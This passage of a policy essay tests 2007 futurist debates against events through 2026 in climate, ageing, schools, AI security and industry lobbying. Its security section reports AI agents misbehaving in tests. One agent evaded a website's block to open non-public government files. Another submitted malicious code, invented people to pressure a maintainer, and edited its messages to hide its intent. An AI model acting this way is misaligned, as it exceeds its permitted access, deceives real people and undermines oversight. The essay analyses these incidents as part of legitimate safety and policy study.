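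Pueyo concludes that the world needs "degrowth", a planned reduction in the material size of the economy, but his thought experiment supports a milder policy. The rebound happens because no government limits total emissions, so a firm cap would stop most of it. With such a cap, efficient machines would be very welcome. Pueyo thus gives a good reason to adopt a climate policy before a superintelligence arrives instead of waiting for one.

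### Did any government act on the promise?

In September 2025 President Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the BBC that AI would help scientists work out how to harness fusion within five years, and that fusion would supply electricity grids in eight to fifteen. In *US energy chief tells BBC nuclear fusion will soon power the world*, Rowlatt summed this up as advice not to worry too much about emissions. Most scientists think commercial fusion is still a long way off.

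In the same interview, Wright defended cutting billions of dollars in subsidies for renewable energy, but he gave a different reason. He said wind had received subsidies for 33 years and solar for 25, and that was long enough. He also said the world would give up fossil fuels "generations from now", which is odd given his forecast that fusion will be on the grid by 2040, so he doesn't seem to have been relying on that forecast.

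At a gas industry conference in Italy that month, interior secretary Doug Burgum called losing the AI race a greater threat than "a degree of climate change", according to *Burgum* (Schonhardt and Hiar, 2025). He said that winning it was "what's going to save the planet" and that rising temperatures were "all solvable". He wanted more fossil fuel to power data centres. His government had meanwhile stopped work on nearly complete offshore wind farms, cancelled a $4.9 billion loan guarantee for the grid and taken back a $20 billion fund for clean energy in poorer areas.

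The administration's dislike of wind power explains this delay better than its belief in AI does. Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeller at Princeton, pointed out that a government in a hurry to power data centres would want every source it could get. Wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 per cent of new American generating capacity in 2024, while buyers of gas turbines faced a wait of at least a year. China, which also wants to win the AI race, has told new data centres in its main computing hubs to get 80 per cent of their electricity from clean sources, so belief in AI is compatible with opposite energy policies.

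The largest decision since then supports the same conclusion. On 14 September 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed most of the 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. Those limits would have required coal plants to capture most of their emissions by 2039 or shut down. When the agency adopted them under President Biden, it projected that they would prevent 1,200 early deaths in 2035 and bring $120 billion in health benefits by 2047, according to KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants*. In announcing the repeal, EPA (2026) estimated savings of $310 billion and talked about reliable, affordable power.

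National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that the EPA based its decision mainly on findings about cost and feasibility. The agency didn't claim that AI would clean up the emissions later. In its fact sheet, it complained that the old limits depended on carbon capture, a technology "not available at the scale and pace required". So the government dropped a climate rule because it doubted a promised technology. McLaren and Markusson shared these doubts about carbon capture, but they wanted governments to make more use of measures that already worked.

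In February the agency had also withdrawn its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for much of its climate regulation. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) describes the reasons as legal arguments. None of these decisions is a documented case of a government postponing climate policy because it expected superintelligence to solve the problem.

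### The electricity that AI uses now

AI's demand for power has also weakened environmental rules. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030. Khoo reports in *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine* (2026) that the agency expects gas and coal to supply over 40 per cent of the increase.

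American officials have repeatedly cited AI data centres' demand for electricity as a reason to relax pollution rules. When Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, first proposed repealing pollution limits for power stations in 2025, he said that AI data centres would soon use nearly 10 per cent of the country's electricity, up from just over 3 per cent, ENR reported. The EPA also gave 47 companies a two-year exemption from rules on mercury and other toxic pollution so that old coal plants could stay open while more data centres were built, according to WMBD Radio.

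*EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push* (Reilly, 2026) describes weaker limits on smog-forming gases from new gas plants. Mint's *Trump EPA Ends Climate Regulations for Power Plants* reports that the administration has also ordered some coal plants to stay open past their scheduled retirement, partly because of data centres.

These are documented losses, and people who live near the plants will breathe dirtier air. Superintelligence is only part of the reason. Companies are building so many data centres partly because they expect far more powerful AI, and partly because customers are already paying for the AI they have. The same officials favoured coal and gas long before they talked about AI. The AI boom arguably gave them a new argument and made the old one more persuasive.

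Voters have been harder to persuade. On 3 November 2026 Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

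Carrico had insisted that people decide through politics who bears the burdens of a technology, and in these towns they did. The votes also count against the idea that grand promises make the public complacent, because people there had heard for years that AI would transform the world and still asked what it would do to their water. But while a town can refuse a building, it can't restore a federal limit on mercury, and a company that loses in one county may build in the next.

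### Longer lives and later retirement

Carrico's main example of a promise that harms ordinary people is about pensions. In 2013 he accused "pampered US Senators quoting futurologists" of exaggerating how fast life expectancy was rising so that they could raise the age for retirement and for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. He didn't name the senators or the futurologists.

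He was right about who had gained. Hilary Waldron, a researcher at the Social Security Administration, compared men who had reached 60 and found in 2007 that the gap between high and low earners had widened greatly. Among men born in 1912, those in the top half of earners could expect to live 1.2 years longer than those in the bottom half. For men born in 1941 the gap was 5.8 years. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States*, measured how much life expectancy rose between 2001 and 2014:

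| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 5 per cent | +2.34 years | +2.91 years |
| Poorest 5 per cent | +0.32 years | +0.04 years |

Raising the retirement age therefore takes a larger share of retirement from the people who have gained the least. Someone who will live for 15 years after 65 loses 13 per cent of that time if the pension starts two years later, while someone who will live for 21 years loses less than 10 per cent.

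It is much less clear that futurologists had anything to do with raising the retirement age. Congress decided in 1983 to raise the age for a full pension gradually from 65 to 67, long before most politicians had heard of transhumanism. In 2010 the leaders of a presidential commission on the deficit proposed raising it to 69 by about 2075, based on official forecasts that lifespans would keep growing at an ordinary pace. Congress didn't adopt the proposal, and the age for Medicare is still 65. The unfairness Carrico described is real, but the increase Congress passed was based on ordinary statistics.

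People who work on ageing usually seek less than immortality. In *In Pursuit of the Longevity Dividend* (2006), Jay Olshansky and colleagues proposed slowing ageing by about seven years. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every seven years, so that delay would halve the risk at each age. It would also halve the risk of many diseases at once, whereas curing cancer leaves people to die of heart disease soon afterwards. They wanted the American government to spend $3 billion a year on this, about 1 per cent of what Medicare then cost.

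The "dividend" is the money that a healthier older population would save and earn. In *Choose radical healthy longevity for all* (2025), the futurist David Wood makes the same case for much more ambitious treatments, arguing that preventing damage to the body early costs less than treating several diseases later. He addresses the objections that this distracts from spreading the medicine people already have and that only the rich will benefit. He rejects the reply that prices always fall. Insulin tripled in price in the United States in 11 years, after inflation, and the newest cancer pills rose sixfold in 14. Wood therefore wants more public research money, and politicians who will stop companies from keeping prices high.

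This is close to what Carrico wanted from medicine, except for the hope that 90-year-olds will be as vigorous as people in their twenties. It shows that a person can have a superlative hope and still argue for ordinary policy.

But the savings are less certain than Wood suggests. Dana Goldman and colleagues (2013), in *Substantial Health and Economic Returns from Delayed Aging May Warrant a New Focus for Medical Research*, estimated that slower ageing would add 2.2 years to the average American life and be worth $7.1 trillion over fifty years. It would also make public pensions much more expensive. They suggested raising the eligibility ages for pensions and Medicare to cover the cost, which is what Carrico feared. A government that raises these ages because of a forecast, rather than waiting until poorer workers are living longer, may take years of benefits from people who never gain the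 extra life.

Public funding for research on ageing is modest. The National Institute on Aging, the main American funder, had about $4.5 billion in 2024, which is about 0.2 per cent of what Medicare and Medicaid cost. Most of that money went to Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. Spending at this scale shows no visible sign that hopes of ending ageing have drained money from ordinary medicine.

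AI has brought larger promises. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten years, and that human lifespans might double. No prominent case has yet come to light of a finance minister delaying new hospitals because of such predictions, though it would be easy to read them as a reason to do so.

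### Schools

Education was on Carrico's list of things that futurists "commandeer", but his example concerned values rather than budgets. He noted that people can call it an enhancement when a school trains children to do well in compulsory exams, even if the children become less critical and less companionable. Whether that is an improvement depends on what schools are for. No machine can settle that question, but people were already arguing about it before there were computers.

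Inventors have been promising to replace teaching for just as long. In 1913 Thomas Edison said that films would make schoolbooks obsolete and completely change the school system within ten years. A century later California came closer to acting on such a promise. After years of budget cuts, many students couldn't get places on the university courses they needed. In January 2013 Governor Jerry Brown helped to launch a trial in which San Jose State University offered cheap online courses with Udacity, a company co-founded by the AI researcher Sebastian Thrun. The university suspended the project in July, after more than half of the students in the first courses failed to pass. The trial was small and short, so it did little harm, and it can't have caused the cuts, which came first.

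People who sell AI now make similar promises. Luis von Ahn, the head of the language app Duolingo, said in 2025 that AI would teach better than people could, and that schools would survive partly because somebody has to look after the children. In March that year, Trump ordered his education secretary to begin closing the Department of Education. The order cited poor test results and the rights of parents and states, and didn't offer AI as a substitute for the department's funding. The closure could still look like a response to such promises, because in April Trump ordered agencies to promote AI in schools.

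The clearest example of school funds going to AI involves software that already exists. Unbound Academy, an online school that teaches academic subjects for two hours a day with AI programs, has applied to several states for public money. Arizona approved it in December 2024. Pennsylvania turned it down the next month, saying that its method was untested. Both states were judging a school and did not have to form a view about superintelligence. Of the three fields, education therefore gives Carrico's claim the least support.

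### When AI is the policy

A supporter of AI can reply that none of this is displacement if AI delivers the promised benefits. Money for a tool that finds tumours is health spending, and money for one that balances an electricity grid is energy spending. In September 2026 Ted Nordhaus listed benefits that building data centres could bring to the grid, clean technology and the environment. In *Could AI Save the Planet?* (2026), he complains that much of the backlash rests on dubious environmental claims. Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) makes the same case from an investor's perspective. This case has some merit. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed because it was unprofitable and is now to reopen.

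Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) reported on a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 80,000 women. Normally two radiologists look at each X-ray. In the trial, a program sorted some of the women's X-rays by risk, and a second radiologist looked only at the riskiest. This found 244 cancers, against 203 under the usual method, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. A health service with too few radiologists should take this result seriously.

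The evidence that AI helps the climate is thinner. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 statements about AI's climate benefits from technology companies and the International Energy Agency. Of these, 26 per cent cited published academic research and 36 per cent cited nothing. Most of the claimed benefits came from older kinds of AI that do one narrow job, such as classifying images, and use little power. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot or image generator had led to a large, verifiable cut in emissions.

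Campaign groups commissioned the analysis, and Khoo, a campaigner, overstates its findings. He writes that 74 per cent of the claims are "completely unproven", but this treats every claim not backed by an academic paper as having no evidence, and some cited other kinds of report. He does give a good example, Google's statement that AI could help to cut the world's emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. Khoo traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which based it on its "experience with clients".

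The International Energy Agency has a more careful estimate, which The News International's *Is AI really fighting climate change?* reports as a cut in emissions of up to 5 per cent by 2035. That cut would be several times as large as the data centres' own emissions. But the estimate assumes that industries everywhere adopt existing uses of AI, and the agency warned that nothing at present ensures they will. Factories and grid operators may first need new rules, better data and trained staff, which are matters for ordinary energy policy.

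The plan to desalinate seawater with nanotechnology and desert solar power has turned out much the same way. Jamais Cascio objected in 2007 that water was a political problem. Another commenter on Amor Mundi thought this too sweeping, since some political problems do have technological solutions, and wanted to look at each case separately.

Both had a point. Solar panels and desalination became far cheaper without molecular machines, and in 2023 Dubai agreed to buy water from a new solar-powered plant for about 37 cents a cubic metre. Israel gets most of its household water from the sea. The two governments used machines they could buy at the time, signed contracts, built pipes and decided who would pay. A dry country that can't borrow the money, or has no coast, still risks water shortages.

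## Security policy, from computer viruses to AI agents

Computer security is a good test of the 2007 quarrel. Carrico, Hughes and the anonymous student each took a position on it that autumn. Since then, governments have had to deal with both ordinary hackers and AI systems that broke into computers without anyone telling them to.

### Malware or machine gods

In his post of 7 September 2007 on Amor Mundi, Carrico told singularitarians to attend to "actually-existing malware" and forget about "Bad Robot Gods". Malware is software written to do harm, such as a virus that steals passwords. In October he wrote that singularitarians came closest to a real subject when they talked about malware, and that anyone who wanted to help with it would probably achieve more outside the movement. He also didn't want security policy to grow without limit, because he thought talk of enormous risks helped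 justify more police power.

Hughes also discussed malware in his talk at the Singularity Summit, the day after Carrico's September post. His example was the Storm Worm, which had taken over as many as two million computers and joined them into a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. On 22 August it accounted for 99 per cent of the 56 million infected messages on the internet. When researchers repeatedly downloaded the program to study it, the botnet flooded their connections with traffic. A security director at IBM said he had never seen an automated response like it.

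Hughes argued that software didn't need human intelligence to cause trouble, any more than rats or cockroaches do. He had looked for cybersecurity experts discussing future threats from AI and found hardly any, so he urged his audience to join the debate. He wanted defences against self-willed software to build on the networks that already identified new viruses. He saw that these defences might have to be AI too, and compared them to war elephants, which soldiers may not be able to control.

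The student found all this baffling. Hughes expected advanced AI to evolve from viruses on the internet, but the student thought it much more likely that somebody would build it on purpose. The student also wrote that "fears about computer viruses are not fears about agents". Unlike a virus, which carries out its author's instructions, an agent finds its own way to a goal. The student hoped that published research would persuade future corporate and military projects to take safety seriously, and mentioned paying for university posts in machine ethics.

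| | Danger to work on | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Carrico | Existing malware | Deal with it through ordinary, accountable security policy |
| Hughes | Malware that grows more independent | Extend virus-detection networks, control exports, license powerful systems |
| The student | Machines that people build to pursue goals | Pay for research on safe design before such machines exist |

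The student was mostly thinking of private donors, so the last entry is a translation into public policy.

Eight years later, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) brought the student's danger and Hughes's together in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, published in a journal of the American armed forces. They pointed out that malware such as the "I Love You" worm of 2000 and Stuxnet in 2010 had done great damage without any hostile feelings, because simple goals set by people were enough. They then asked what would happen if such software could adapt, and quoted Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that, without special precautions, a system with a goal "will try to break into other machines", because extra resources help with almost any goal.

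Eshelman and Derrick complained that US Cyber Command, which defends military networks, focused on human hackers and paid no explicit attention to artificial agents. As a modest remedy, they asked the Defense Department for a working group on AI and for research into giving machines ethics.

### A model too good at hacking to release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The programme's first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

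An AI company has an interest in calling its own product dangerously powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that claim half right for Mythos Preview. The research group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model could exploit a known flaw. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model directly, also called it "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

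The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had offered up to $100 million worth of use of the model, and an older model used that much might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked open-source software whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Users also reported that people still had to direct the model and check its results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

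*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat such abilities as a national security risk. In June the American government did so, imposing export controls on two of Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted them by the end of the month, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In 2007, Hughes had told singularitarians to talk to the people who ran export controls on software, though there was little AI for them to control then.

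### Agents that broke in

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was collecting figures on public spending on medicines in an internal test. An Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, refused it some information. The agent got round the block and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI said the files contained combined health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Government systems didn't detect the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August and told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported.

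This was a small incident compared with other Australian data breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that attackers exposed the data of about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank in 2022, and of 12.9 million people through the prescription service MediSecure, which went into administration after the attack.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that officials will consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Australia had already acted on ordinary breaches by raising its penalties for serious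 privacy breaches in 2022, which weakens any criticism that its response to this incident is a distraction from larger ones.

The British incident caused no known harm but is more disturbing. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, it had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse and left the internet connected. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

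In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. Nobody had told any of them to deceive people. AISI called this a kind of goal-directed deception that had been "largely theoretical" until recently.

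AISI cautioned that the bad runs were few and the conditions unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, though agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. It was also unclear how far the agent was treating its targets as part of the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that question by recreating the situation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Adding a clear statement that the target was a real person with no part in the test didn't reduce the attacks (The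 Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

Models can also differ greatly in how often they attack. According to Kumari, Anthropic replayed the test from shortly before the attack, and Mythos 5 attacked in 83 per cent of the replays. The rates for three other models ranged from 0 to 13 per cent.

### The theft that hardly needed AI

At the end of October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* reported that the FBI blamed North Korea and that Binance covered its customers' losses. At first there was no sign of AI, and security experts quoted on 30 October in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) traced the weakness to how the exchange held its assets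 and approved withdrawals.

Binance's report of 3 November described a slower attack that began in June. The attackers used a fake job interview and malicious software hidden in an advertisement to get into the computers of two engineers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two more. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that this tool was the new element and that the other steps needed no language model. Those steps relied on a false recruiter, reused login details and overly broad staff permissions, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*.

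A security officer in 2007 would have recognised nearly all of this. But the AI tool matters because Binance had installed it for its own staff. A company that gives software wide access to its computers also gives thieves a new way in, even if the software always works as intended.

### How the positions of 2007 have fared

| Claim in 2007 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Carrico: existing malware deserves the attention | Right about most of the damage so far |
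| Carrico: the chance of dangerous AI is close to zero | Wrong about deceptive agents; superintelligence has not arrived |
| Hughes: self-willed AI may evolve from viruses | No known case |
| Hughes: defenders may need AI of their own | Right |
| The student: people will build advanced AI on purpose | Right |
| The student: fears of viruses and of agents are unrelated | Right about the causes, mostly wrong about the defences |

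Carrico's best evidence is the size of the losses. Human thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, while the OpenAI agent took some statistics and file names. He could also fairly say that none of the agents of 2026 was a "Robot God", since the British one failed to fool a volunteer who was checking code. But he had told people to ignore the whole subject, and a program that invents people to deceive a stranger is no longer a "made up non-risk". Small losses so far are also weak evidence about a danger that grows as the machines become more capable.

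His division between real malware and imaginary AI has also become harder to maintain, because AI now helps people find the flaws that malware exploits. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours. If that is roughly right, even someone who cares only about ordinary viruses has to consider AI.

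Hughes was wrong about where the danger would come from. The Storm Worm was also weaker evidence than he made it sound, because its creators had programmed it to attack researchers, whereas nobody programmed Mythos 5 to invent false identities. His advice was better than his forecast, because governments did first have to deal with misbehaving AI in cybersecurity, and people who had joined that debate in 2007 would have been well placed.

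He was also right about the elephant. In July 2026 Anthropic began searching its records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found four incidents. An earlier search, which also relied on AI, had overlooked a batch of transcripts that contained one of them. So defenders already depend on AI, even though it misses things.

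The student made the best forecast. Companies deliberately built the dangerous systems, which differ from viruses in the way the student described. A security team can remove a virus once it knows what the code looks like, but an agent that meets a barrier may try another route, and repairing one website doesn't change what the agent will do at the next.

But the student drew too sharp a line between the two. A stolen password or malicious code does the same damage whether a person or an agent uses it, and the same precautions often stop both. Carrico told the student that connecting the two fears wasn't absurd, although he meant a connection in people's imaginations.

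### What security officials took from Friendly AI

No government is known to use the Friendly AI design that Yudkowsky published in 2001. Ordinary security practice stopped the British agents. General monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving AISI's systems, and staff shut down the tests within an hour. The project's maintainer read the code and rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI afterwards advised businesses to practise "standard cyber hygiene", which means basic protections and care with code from strangers.

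Project Glasswing also builds on an ordinary practice. Security researchers have long told software makers about flaws privately, so that the makers can repair them before criminals find out. Anthropic did much the same on a larger scale. Automated defence is not new either. In 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited teams to compete in building systems that could analyse software security without human help, a competition that Eshelman and Derrick mention.

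The influence of Friendly AI is easier to see in what officials now test for. Tests of hacking ability measure what a model can do, whereas Yudkowsky asked whether a very capable machine would want the right things. Officials now ask a more modest version of his question under the name "alignment", a word his institute helped to spread in the 2010s. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. After the July incident, AISI repaired its security and investigated alignment as a separate cause.

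That investigation was part of a wider programme. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. In February 2026 AISI announced grants to 60 alignment projects, from a fund that had reached £27 million. The word has also entered policy in Australia, where the review called on the government to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

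It is hard to say how much credit the early writers deserve for this. The tests are experiments on trained language models, which Yudkowsky didn't foresee in 2001, and anyone who watched enough agents would probably have noticed them cheating. But Omohundro had warned about break-ins eighteen years before AISI connected Mythos 5 to the internet. AISI admits that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. It also says that telling models with alignment training not to deceive real people hadn't seemed clearly necessary. Officials who had taken the old speculation more seriously might have closed the connection sooner.

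AISI and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from similar worries. Yudkowsky relied more on the machine's goals than on restrictions, whereas AISI now says that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits. This is a natural view for a security engineer and sensible for the agents of 2026. But Yudkowsky was thinking about a machine far cleverer than the people trying to contain it, and nothing that happened in 2026 tests whether he was right about such a machine.

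Fear of powerful AI seems to have helped ordinary security work more than it has displaced it. Project Glasswing paid for repairs to everyday software that human criminals could also have attacked. After the Medicare breach, Australia's minister for government services asked for the data on the old website to be moved to a better-protected one, which was worth doing anyway. But AI security does compete with ordinary cybersecurity for expert staff. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find enough qualified people to test AI models and investigate incidents, and many of them would presumably come from ordinary cybersecurity.

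Better passwords and newer websites can't change how a company trains its next model. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee has therefore recommended placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, with "employee-like access" to their systems. Parliament has not yet acted on the recommendation, and most of the laboratories are in other countries.

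## Whose interests and authority the talk of superintelligence serves

Many of the people who warn that AI could end humanity are also building it, including several who signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Two weeks before the statement appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Critics have said that such alarm is good for business and that talk of an emergency shifts decisions from citizens to experts.

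### Alarm as advertising

A company that warns its product might destroy the world also implies that the product is powerful, which will appeal to some investors. The warning may also draw lawmakers' attention to future machines and away from the question of whose books the company copied to train its current one.

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba describes how AI companies argue that nobody can trust every developer to build a safe machine, so only prominent firms with strong internal controls should have a licence. He says the companies are manoeuvring for privilege, secrecy and deregulation all at once. He also thinks that engineers who call their own product a possible catastrophe should lose professional credibility, but that in practice they gain a reputation for conscience.

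He has a point about credibility, since AI companies warn that superintelligence could be dangerous while trying to build it. They usually answer that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. That may be true, but it is also very convenient for them, and outsiders can't easily check how careful they are.

His account of what the companies want is less convincing, because licences are a form of regulation. A company can want both licences and deregulation only if it expects to write the rules itself. The White House Accord of September 2026 comes close to letting companies do that, because it relies on six of them to keep their promises.

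### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the problem to the beliefs behind the industry. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven of these beliefs: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to colonise space and eventually re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a movement for clearer thinking that grew around Yudkowsky's writings. Longtermists, who once included Torres, hold that improving the far future is a moral priority.

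In a conversation published as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to save space. Bostrom, for example, has ties to nearly all seven movements, and listing them each time made their paper unmanageable. Their historical argument goes roughly like this:

1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
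2. Some of them wanted to go beyond humanity altogether, and this became transhumanism.
3. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and other new technologies offered faster means to the same end.
4. Transhumanists and their allies then shaped the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres conclude that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that the builders use talk of "safety" to evade accountability.

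Some of this is well founded. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading eugenicist. Grba recounts that Bostrom wrote in a 1996 email that white people were more intelligent than black people, and that his apology in 2023 didn't withdraw the claim. But these examples can't show how common such views are among thousands of engineers. An idea's origins also reveal little about the views of people who use it now. Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, helped to invent the P value, which the Zurich researchers used to test the distraction claim.

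The label also groups opponents together. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything and objects to treating such different philosophies as one movement. Hughes co-wrote an essay dismissing the idea as a conspiracy theory. Torres acknowledges two camps, "accelerationists" and "doomers", but says they share a vision of the future and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody. That difference matters a great deal to governments, because accelerationists want to build AGI quickly and many doomers want to ban it.

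Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the history. They urge researchers to give up on building an all-knowing system and work on defined tasks that they can develop safety protocols for. A hospital can use known cancer cases to test a program that reads X-rays, but nobody can write a complete test for a machine meant to do everything. Karnofsky took existential risk seriously, but in 2012 he too preferred "tool" AI to agents, for partly similar reasons.

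### What the companies backed and fought

Most of the companies that raised alarm about superintelligence didn't welcome laws on extreme risk, which counts against the idea that the alarm was a way to steer regulation away from present conduct.

| Measure | In favour | Against, or withholding support |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investors Andreessen Horowitz |
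| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Several trade groups; OpenAI and Meta did not endorse it |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban proposed in 2025 |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which dealt almost entirely with catastrophe, about fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate to require licences. It said that such rules should come from the federal government. The bill was also opposed by Meta, whose chief scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the fear of extinction. So a company's public alarm was a poor guide to how it would treat a bill. This supports the critics' claim that the warnings are publicity, because a warning that doesn't commit a company to anything looks like publicity. But it weakens their claim that companies want lawmakers to concentrate on doomsday, because a company that wanted this would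 hardly oppose a bill about catastrophe.

The campaign for federal pre-emption supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Its plan would have let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, so it would have threatened California's and New York's frontier AI laws more than many laws on everyday harms. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic supports the states with stricter rules.

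The House draft of June 2026, which offered audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws, fits the charge better. But its main duties applied only to developers that built the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A large company that wanted to use regulation against small rivals would have asked for duties that applied to them.

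### What they spent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. In their filings, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. The watchdog group POGO put the total at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

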